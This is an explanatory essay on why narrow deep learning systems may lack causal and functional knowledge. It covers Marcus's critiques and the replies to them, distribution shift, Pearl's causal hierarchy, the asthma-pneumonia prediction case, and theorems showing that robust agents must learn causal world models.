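# Why the limits of narrow AI matter for safety: causal understanding and knowledge of what objects are for

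## What was claimed about deep learning, and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its main tool is the neural network, a program with many layers of simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted by an algorithm during training. The idea is decades old, but it came to dominate artificial intelligence after 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton almost halved the error rate in a well-known contest for recognising objects in photographs. On 23 November that year, Markoff (2012) reported in The New York Times on the technique's gains in computer vision, speech recognition and drug design, and on the prospect of machines that converse, drive cars and work in factories.

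Two days later Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a cooler assessment in The New Yorker. He called deep learning important work with immediate practical uses, and then listed what it lacked. He has since reprinted the passage twice, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), and in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. It makes four separate claims about deep learning techniques:

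- They "lack ways of representing causal relationships", such as the one between a disease and its symptoms.
- They will probably have trouble learning abstract ideas, for which his examples are "sibling" and "identical to".
- They have "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".
- They are "still a long way from integrating abstract knowledge", which includes what objects are, what they are for and how people typically use them.

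The claims differ in strength. The claim about causes is unqualified, so a single deep network that represents a causal relationship would refute it. The claim about abstract ideas is only a prediction of difficulty. "No obvious ways" describes what researchers could see in 2012, and "a long way" is an estimate of distance that a later success would not contradict. Whether Marcus was right therefore depends on which wording is tested. The claims about causes and the uses of objects bear most directly on safety, because a system that acts in the world changes things and has to deal with objects.

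### How a classifier learns

The typical deep learning system of 2012 was a classifier, which maps an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of labels. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's pioneers, described the training procedure in a review for Nature. People collect a large set of images and label each one with its category. The network receives an image and produces a score for each category. At the start, these scores are useless. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the desired ones. For every adjustable number in the network, called a weight, the algorithm works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

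In symbols, write w for the weights, f_w(x) for the scores that the network gives to image x, y for the correct label, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and ∇L(w), the gradient, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and repeats the step until the average loss stops falling.

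The builders then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training, called the test set. For *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted 2017), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. On the test images, its top choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five choices missed the correct label 17.0% of the time. Both error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system.

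A test score of this kind estimates how well the network will do on similar images, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. The estimate may not hold for other kinds of images. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the label. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits of information about the world. For 1,000 categories, that is about ten bits per image, none of which concern what the object does. The network may still learn a good deal in training. LeCun and colleagues explained that its early layers come to detect edges, later layers detect arrangements of edges, and still later layers detect the parts of familiar objects. But training favours these features only as far as they help the network pick the label.

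### Naming a traffic cone, and knowing what it is for

When a classifier outputs "traffic cone" for a photograph, its test score measures how often it names objects correctly. The score does not measure functional knowledge, which is knowledge of what an object is for, how people use it and what it can do. For example, road crews set out traffic cones to keep drivers away from hazards, and manufacturers make the cones light and soft so that a car that hits one suffers little damage.

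If a prankster removes the cones around an open trench, the trench is still there, and a driver may end up in it. A system that has learned only which things appear together in photographs could easily go wrong here, because across many street scenes the absence of cones is decent evidence that the road is sound. This inference works for streets one only observes, but it fails once somebody intervenes and takes the cones away.

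Someone can have one of these abilities without the others, so a test of labels measures only naming. A visitor who has never heard the English word "cone" can look at the trench and work out why the cones stand round it. A system trained on text might repeat that cones warn drivers but fail to work out what happens when the cones disappear.

### Narrow systems and distribution shift

A narrow system performs well on one kind of task but cannot apply what it learned to others. A system's training distribution is the range of cases its training examples came from, along with how often each case occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the system is used on. Being narrow is a different weakness from performing badly under distribution shift. For example, a traffic cone detector that works at night, in rain and in foreign cities handles distribution shift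 well, but it is still narrow because it cannot apply what it learned to other tasks.

DeepMind's Atari-playing system illustrates both. It matched or beat human experts on many games, but it learned each game separately and carried nothing over from one to the next. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor on slightly changed versions of the brick-breaking game Breakout, with the paddle at a different height or a wall in the middle of the screen, and it failed. Marcus took this as evidence that such systems had never learned what a wall or a paddle is.

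Shifts come in several kinds. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter that, once installed in an email program, receives messages that are much longer than its training messages and come from a different time zone. The probability that a message with given features is spam has not changed. Under label shift, the categories become more or less common but each still looks the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses diagnosis as an example where this assumption fits, because diseases cause symptoms. Under concept shift, the definition of the label changes, as it would if a road authority began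 to count flat rubber markers as cones.

In the diagnosis example, choosing which assumption to make requires knowing what causes what, and somebody has to bring that knowledge to the data.

### The dispute of 2018

Marcus's *A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, lists ten concerns about deep learning, several of which extend the 2012 passage. Marcus wrote that these systems learn correlations between inputs and outputs "with no inherent representation of causality". A network can easily learn that height and vocabulary are correlated across a population, but it less easily represents the reason, which is that children grow taller while they learn words, though neither causes the other. He complained that researchers made networks learn everything from data even where the facts were well known, as when one group trained a network on falling towers of blocks without giving it any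 physics. He also thought deep learning presumed a stable world. As a warning, he cited Google Flu Trends, which at first predicted flu well from web searches but then missed the peak of the 2013 season. His concerns implied that engineers could not assume a system that worked in one setting would work in the next.

Marcus thought most of these concerns stemmed from a problem he had found in experiments in 1997, that networks could fill in gaps among their training examples (interpolation) but could not go beyond them (extrapolation). He trained small networks to return the number they were given, written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, a network returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last output unit to switch on.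 Adding more units or layers did not help.

Marcus's evidence for the ten concerns was uneven. On failures away from the training examples, he had his own experiments and several newer ones. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, for example, had inserted misleading sentences into the passages of a reading test and seen the mean accuracy of sixteen models fall from 75% to 36%. On causation and common sense, he relied mainly on argument and on a lack of attempts, which is much weaker evidence than a record of failures. He observed that little work in deep learning had tried to address causality. He also posed questions that people answer without training, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had tried deep learning on them.

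The replies came within days. In a tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, Thomas Dietterich, whom Marcus counts among the founders of machine learning, called the article disappointing. He also complained that it barely addressed achievements such as machine translation. His more substantial objection, as reported in Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), was that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", so that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation from that representation. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. He agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples.

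Dietterich's objection somewhat weakens the unqualified version of the causal claim. If networks build internal representations that nobody designed, the architecture alone does not rule out that some of them represent causes, although good translation does not show that any do. LeCun's distinction between the method and the way people had mostly trained it has held up well, since the training signal is what changed most in the following years. Marcus had considered other training signals, such as grouping unlabelled data or predicting the next frame of a video. He judged that systems trained this way would still need vast amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables like those in algebra. The exchange was bad-tempered, but there was a real disagreement about whether a different training signal would remove the limits, which experiments could settle.

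The argument resumed that November. In his Nautilus essay, Marcus conceded to Dietterich that nobody had proved formal limits on deep learning and that the method was still changing, but maintained that the observed failures were strong evidence of some limit. He pointed to a classifier that had labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow. He wrote that snow often surrounds a snowplow, but that the plow is what makes it one. On this reading, a system that doesn't know what an object is can fail even to name it correctly.

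LeCun later partly accepted the criticism. In 2021 he, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the assumption of identical training and test distributions is unrealistic, and that the best systems tend to do worse when they move from the laboratory to the field. Bengio and colleagues also listed training networks to capture the causal properties of the world as an open problem. They disagreed with Marcus chiefly about the remedy. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, whereas they wanted networks that could do the same work with vectors of numbers.

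### Why the claim does not carry over to the models of 2026

A general-purpose model is a large model, usually trained on text and images, that handles many tasks. Most of its training needs no human labels. In the self-supervised training that Bengio and colleagues describe, the network predicts missing words in a passage, and the original passage supplies the answers. Ordinary text contains many sentences about why crews put out cones and what happened after someone took them away. Some grasp of causes and uses would help a network predict such sentences, though it might also predict many of them by imitating similar sentences. Marcus's 2018 paper does not settle whether these models gain that grasp, because it was about classification and excluded generative models in a footnote.

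The models also differ in what they can output. A classifier with 1,000 labels has no output that could express what a cone is for, so the claim about functional knowledge is true of it almost by construction. A general-purpose model answers the question readily, and the difficulty is telling whether it is recalling something similar from its training text or using knowledge that it can apply to a situation nobody has written about. General-purpose models are also harder to test. A classifier's builders know which images they held back, but when a model is trained on an enormous body of text, it is often unclear whether the training data included a test question or a near copy of it.

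Marcus applies his criticism to the newer models too. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he reviewed his earlier statements, including that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language, and marked them "still true". He may be right about some of them, but the evidence has to come from tests of the newer models. Classifiers are also still in use, and what he wrote in 2012 applies to them with little change.

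### Reliability and extrapolation

The dispute matters for safety first because it bears on reliability. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* reports his view that 80% accuracy may be fine for advertising or recommendations, but not for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles. An average can also hide where the errors fall. A detector could recognise 99% of the cones in its test set and still miss nearly every cone lying on its side in snow, if the test set contains few such pictures. A system that knew what cones are for could still infer the hazard from a trench and a parked digger. The question for safety is therefore how reliable systems that may lack this knowledge are when conditions differ from those of their tests.

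The other question is how far we can extrapolate from the abilities a system has shown to those nobody has tested. This works fairly well with people. Someone who can name a traffic cone nearly always knows what to do when they encounter one, so a driving examiner doesn't need to check. In 2016, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, proposed a similar rule for machines. He said that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second. Marcus replied that machines still failed at many things people do in a second, including understanding sentences.

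François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library, warned in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that people who see a network caption a picture assume it understands the picture, and are then surprised by absurd captions for slightly unusual ones. He also wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a description of a software product into working code, which general-purpose models now do routinely. People impressed by the captions assume that abilities occur together in machines as they do in people. An evaluator makes the same assumption when deciding that a dangerous ability must be far off because a simpler one is missing.

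## Why accurate prediction does not reveal causes

A classifier could learn the exact probability of every label for every input and still be badly wrong about what happens when somebody changes something. More training on the same kind of data would not help. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that this limit applied to almost all the machine learning of the time.

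### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, according to the information that an answer requires.

Questions of association are about how seeing one thing should change our belief in another, such as how a symptom should change a doctor's diagnosis. We write this as P(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs. A shop can estimate from its sales records how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. A classifier's output is also this kind of estimate.

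Questions of intervention are about what will happen if we do something, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Pearl writes P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x, whatever value X would otherwise have had. His example is predicting what happens if a shop doubles a price. The shop's records may include times when the price was high, but whatever raised it then, perhaps a shortage, may also have affected how much people bought.

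Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. The probability in question is written P(y_x|x′,y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

The do-notation gets its exact meaning from a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model as a list of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from background factors and some of the other variables. Running all the functions gives the probabilities that an observer would see. To compute do(X = x), one replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every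 other function alone. For instance, when a prankster removes the cones around a trench, the usual rule for where cones stand no longer applies, but whatever put the trench there is unaffected.

Even experiments do not always settle counterfactual questions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case in which half of patients recover, with or without treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. A trial would give the same result either way, so it cannot show whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

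### Two lamps with hidden wiring

Even with only two variables, observing how they vary together is not enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them. Suppose a panel has two lamps, X and Y, and someone records every minute which are on. X is on half the time. When X is on, Y is on 80% of the time, and when X is off, Y is on 20% of the time.

In one possible wiring, X causes Y. A random device turns X on or off with equal probability, and Y matches X 80% of the time. In another, Y causes X. The random device turns Y on or off in the same way, and X matches Y 80% of the time.

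| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(X=1, Y=0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X=0, Y=1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(X=0, Y=0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first five rows are the same for both wirings, so even a very long record of the lamps can't show which wiring is in use. Now someone connects X to a battery so that it stays on. If X causes Y, then Y is on 80% of the time. If Y causes X, the random device still controls Y, and Y is on half the time as before.

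Under either wiring, a network that learns to predict Y from X reaches its lowest loss by giving 0.8 when X is on and 0.2 when X is off. The loss depends only on the recorded pairs, so nothing in training favours the correct wiring. A million more records would only make these estimates more precise. Pearl reports that researchers often objected when he put deep learning on the same level as textbook curve fitting, because deep learning tries to avoid fitting its data too closely. He replied that the goal makes no difference as long as the system optimises only some property of the observed data.

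The same example shows why causal knowledge matters for reliability. Connecting the battery is a distribution shift, and the trained network's prediction of 0.8 remains correct under only one of the two wirings. Pearl concluded that a system needs a causal model of its environment to be robust to changing conditions, since associations alone do not identify which mechanisms a change has affected.

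### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which they call the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, the probabilities at a lower level do not determine all the probabilities at a higher one. In these models, observation alone cannot settle the result of every intervention. Answering questions at one level therefore generally requires information from that level or a higher one. More computing power or more data from a lower level does not change this.

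"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. The possible models, grouped by the probabilities they give at all three levels, form a region with a volume, and the models where any collapse occurs take up none of that volume. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as when X is a coin flip and Y always equals X because X causes it. In that case, observations and experiments together determine the answer to every counterfactual question about the two.

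The "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. Every causal model, without exception, has a rival that fits the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention. When some variables depend on others, one can build the rival by letting a single hidden factor set all of them, so that none affects any other. When no variable depends on another, one can add an effect that does not change the observations. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the recovery rate is 50% both for patients who took a drug and for those who did not, so the drug looks useless. But giving it to everyone would raise the rate to 75%, because the patients it would help are those who normally never get it.

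The theorem counts all of these rivals, including some that are contrived, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might guess right fairly often. That preference does not help with the lamps, because the two wirings are equally simple.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gives a well-known medical example. In the mid-1990s, a project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

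Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so these patients usually went straight to hospital and often to intensive care. The patients probably also sought help sooner, because they pay more attention to their breathing. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

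Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Invented figures | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Deaths with intensive care | 6% | 5% |
| Deaths without intensive care | 30% | 12% |
| Deaths overall, as observed | 8.4% | 10.6% |

The bottom row is a weighted average of the two rows above it. For asthma patients it is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%, and for the others it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.6%. A model that learned from these records without knowing who received intensive care would correctly predict fewer deaths among asthma patients. Suppose a hospital uses these predictions to decide who can do without intensive care. If the death rates in the table would stay the same whichever patients received intensive care, then P(death | do(no intensive care), asthma) is 30%, against 12% for the others. If none of 1,000 asthma patients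 received intensive care, deaths among them would rise from 84 to 300.

The model's predictions are accurate, but they don't show the hospital how patients would fare under different treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, made this point about a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern. He considered the model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors used it to decide on treatment.

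The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients. They could fix the asthma problem, for example by leaving asthma patients out of the training data, but they could not read the networks to check for other such patterns, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing a weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. It learned the asthma pattern too, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains those patterns as well.

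The explanation for the asthma pattern comes from the doctors' judgement. Nobody tested it by withholding care, which would have been unethical. The researchers also didn't find the pattern inside the neural networks; they inferred it was there because the rule learner had found it. The case is poor evidence of a special weakness in deep learning, because the pattern was in the data and several quite different methods learned it.

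If a hospital had acted on the asthma prediction, the extra deaths would at least have exposed the problem. Other harmful models continue to look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, and reserves it for those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would benefit. They die even sooner, and the model separates the two groups better than before. Conversely, when doctors use a model to direct a helpful treatment to high-risk patients, its accuracy can fall because the treatment works. Monitoring a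 model's accuracy after installation, a common safeguard, can therefore miss a harmful model or flag a helpful one.

### Where causal information can come from

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. It applies to a learner that has only observations, and most learners can have more than that.

Data from experiments can reveal causes. Someone who switches lamp X on a hundred times and finds Y on about 80 times can be fairly confident that X affects Y. Medical trials follow the same principle, assigning treatments at random so that nothing about the patients influences who gets which. The theorem limits what a given kind of data can establish, not what a network can represent, so it doesn't support Marcus's 2012 claim that deep learning techniques lack ways of representing causal relationships. A network trained on the results of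 switching the lamps could learn the right answer for either wiring. Marcus's conclusion largely holds for classifiers trained on photographs that people merely collected, but mainly because of the data rather than the network.

Added assumptions can sometimes stand in for an experiment. Suppose that asthma is the only thing that influences both who receives intensive care and who dies. Pearl then gives the formula

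P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

where z is whether the patient has asthma. In words, take the death rate within each group and average the rates according to the groups' shares of all patients. If 10% of the patients in the invented hospital have asthma, the raw records show 5.3% of patients dying with intensive care and 12.2% without it. The formula gives 5.1% and 13.8%. The raw comparison understates the benefit because doctors send the more vulnerable patients to intensive care. Pearl points out that data on these three variables cannot test the assumption. If doctors also picked out the sicker patients within each group, the formula would give a wrong answer and nothing in the records would reveal it.

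A system that acts produces its own experimental data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, and Bareinboim and colleagues place this on the level of intervention. Pearl placed it slightly lower, at "level one and three-fourths", in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). His reason was that a program that has learned the effects of two chess moves cannot use them to infer the effect of a third it has never tried. (Chess programs that search ahead do evaluate new moves, but they have the rules of the game, which serve as a causal model.) Researchers have since proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes with enough different changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

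In the same interview, Pearl revised his argument when asked about ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said he had not considered that training text might itself contain causal information. For example, a medical article may report that a drug halved deaths in a randomised trial, which is a fact about an intervention, and a language model can learn it by predicting words. *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, by the philosopher Justin Tiehen, argues that a system that only observes may be unable to detect causation, but can still find the word "cause" in a text as easily as the word "red". Such a system could answer causal questions correctly just by learning which words go together. Tiehen adds that it would depend entirely on writing by people who can act and imagine. This dependence matters most when a system faces an intervention that nobody has described.

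Pearl kept part of his position. With some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly answered a puzzle from his book with Mackenzie about whether a prisoner would have lived if one of two soldiers in a firing squad had held his fire. But Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He offered no test results for this, and he was discussing a 2023 system.

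Pietsch (2026) is more optimistic about what text can teach. In *Words as Difference Makers*, he argues that language models learn causal structure by comparing word sequences across a huge range of contexts, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. But an experimenter chooses what to vary, while the circumstances people write about vary for reasons that may also affect the outcome, as they did with the asthma patients.

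Knowing what causes what is also not enough to calculate the size of an effect. Pearl's formula requires the death rates and the share of patients with asthma as well as the assumption about causes. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models know such figures, using ten sources of US statistics on subjects such as health, income and crime. The models did poorly overall, and Plečko and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge of interventions must be limited too. This inference is fair for effects that a model would have to compute, but it does not hold for effects reported in the model's training data, because a model that has learned the result of a trial does not need to derive it.

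A model can also have the causal information it needs and fail to use it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small networks of the kind used for language on artificial worlds, then gave them four records from a new world and asked what an intervention on X would do to Y. In all 50 test worlds, raising X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. A model given only experimental records got the direction of the effect right in 41 worlds. A model given only observational records, which do not contain the answer, got it right in 7 and reversed it in 29. A third model, given two records of each kind, was right in 18 worlds and reversed the direction in 19. When Xun removed the observational records without retraining this model, it was right in 7 of 9 worlds. It had evidently learned to use experimental evidence, but often followed the correlation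 when it had both kinds. These networks had about 26 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a general-purpose model. In a version with 930 million, the model with mixed records still reversed the direction in 31.8% of worlds, compared with 6% for the model with only experimental records.

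## Proofs that robust agents must have learned a causal model

The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can learn from observations, but it does not settle whether a system needs causal knowledge to perform well when conditions change. A network might perform well without it, for example because its design happens to favour patterns that still hold under new conditions. Many networks adapt to new tasks although nobody gave them a causal model.

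The idea that good control requires a model is much older than deep learning. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people usually take to mean that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind note in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that the theorem proves much less. It shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and the response could be the same for every state. An open drain keeps a basin empty whatever the tap does, so it would count as a model of the tap. Richens and Everitt proved a result without this loophole.

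### An agent that copes with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt describe the world as a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. An agent, meaning any system that makes decisions to achieve something, observes some of these variables and makes one decision. A utility function then scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision given what it observes. Its regret is the expected utility that it loses by not using the best policy:

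δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

For example, suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the best policy is right 90% of the time. An agent that is right 87% of the time has a regret of 0.03.

Richens and Everitt then change the conditions through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Examples include keeping a lamp switched on and shifting every object in a picture to the left. They also allow mixtures, where one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. These interventions make sense whichever way the causal arrows run, so specifying them does not reveal the causal structure. The agent is told which intervention has taken place, but it cannot retrain under the new conditions. Its task is easier than an uninformed agent's, so an uninformed agent must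 also know whatever this agent must know.

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost every decision task, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the whole causal network behind the utility. The network specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, and it includes variables that the agent never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate network, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. This network may miss some weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these interventions.

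"Almost every" has the same technical meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a variable that affects only another variable's spread around its average. If this does not change the expected utility of any decision, the best decision stays the same, and the agent does not need to learn about the variable. The theorem also assumes that some change in conditions would alter the best policy, and that the decision does not affect the other variables that the utility depends on.

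### Reading the wiring from an agent's bets

The proof works by varying the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's decision switches. For example, with lamp X from the previous section fixed on, lamp Y is on 80% of the time if X causes Y, but only 50% of the time if Y causes X.

Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on, without seeing either lamp, and scores 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. With probability q, someone fixes X on and leaves Y alone. With probability 1 − q, someone fixes Y off. The agent knows q. Write p for P(Y on | do(X on)). Y is then on with probability qp, so "on" becomes the better bet once qp passes 0.5, and an optimal agent switches from "off" to "on" at

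q = 0.5 / p

An observer who sees the switch at q = 0.625 can calculate that p = 0.8. If Y causes X, p is 0.5, and "on" becomes as good an answer as "off" only at q = 1. To check that X affects Y, the observer repeats the procedure with X fixed off, mixing in cases where someone fixes Y on, and finds that fixing X off leaves Y on only 20% of the time.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the observer would infer only that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. That range still rules out the other wiring.

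In a larger network, the observer works backwards. They first find the probabilities of the variables that directly affect the utility, then use the same procedure to find the probabilities of those variables' causes, and so on. Richens and Everitt used this procedure to recover causal networks from the decisions of simulated agents in 1,000 random tasks, each with two hidden variables. They found it surprising that an agent's choices in a single decision task, taken across all the mixtures, reveal how variables it has never seen affect one another, because the agent only has to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

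### Doctors and classifiers

Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who judges patients' risk from their signs and medical history. The doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot make random decisions to see what happens. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are related. The theorem implies that a medical AI that adapts equally well must have learned this too.

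The theorem is less practical than the example suggests, because a doctor works in a limited range of wards and the proof requires robustness to every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including many that no hospital could bring about. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal network, but they did not prove how much.

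The theorem also implies that a system whose decisions do not encode roughly the right causal network must have high regret under at least one of the interventions. The neural networks that predicted pneumonia deaths would have failed in this way if they had learned the asthma pattern and hospitals had acted on it. The theorem does not identify which intervention will lead to high regret, so engineers still have to find it by testing or by asking people who know the field, as the pneumonia researchers did.

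Classification falls within the theorem, because labelling a picture does not change what is in it. The decision is the label, and utility rises as loss falls. Suppose the label is a disease and the features are its symptoms. To classify well under every known change to either, a system must have learned that the disease causes the symptoms. Without further assumptions, no number of labelled examples from one hospital can establish this. Unlabelled data from other hospitals can help, because if the symptoms change after someone intervenes on the disease, the disease affects the symptoms.

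Causal Incentives (2024), the research group behind the theorem, concluded in slides about it that a system which cannot learn the causal model cannot generalise. This is right if generalising means coping with all the interventions the theorem covers. A system without the causal model may still cope with milder changes, such as slightly darker photographs.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that only has to work on its training distribution, because such a classifier faces no interventions. The network that learned to predict lamp Y from lamp X has zero regret as long as nobody touches the panel. A high score on test images from the same collection as the training images is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned causes. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, this theorem holds for any architecture, so it gives no reason to think that neural networks are less able than other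 systems to learn causes.

### An agent that can pursue many goals

General-purpose systems also have to handle new goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for this case. The environment has a finite number of states, and any state can be reached from any other. The agent sees the current state and takes an action, which leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. A world model, in this paper, is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

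A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The failure rate d measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

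Suppose an agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n. An observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. For example, even an agent with d = 0.9 must meet the 0.07 bound if it keeps to that failure rate up to depth 1,001.

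This proof also relies on bets. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require it to try a certain action n times in a certain state. One goal is met if the action produces a given outcome at most r times, and the other if it does so more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If the action produces the outcome 30% of the time and n is 100, a good agent will choose "more than r" while r is low and switch to "at most r" when r reaches about 30. The proof needs only about n goals of this kind for each transition, so an agent could fail most other goals and its choices would still reveal the probabilities.

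Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate expected from the formula. This is encouraging for the method, though an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a hospital or a road.

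### How little some agents need to know

An agent whose goals concern only the very next state can be optimal without a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot usefully narrow down any transition probability by observing the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A robot choosing between two doors makes the same choice whether they open 90% and 80% of the time or 30% and 10%.

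A single fixed goal does not require much knowledge either, even if reaching it takes many steps. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns about it from seeing the best policy for one reward. With s states and m actions, they learn exactly s × log₂(m) bits. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. A narrow system can therefore do its one task perfectly while its behaviour encodes very little about how its environment works.

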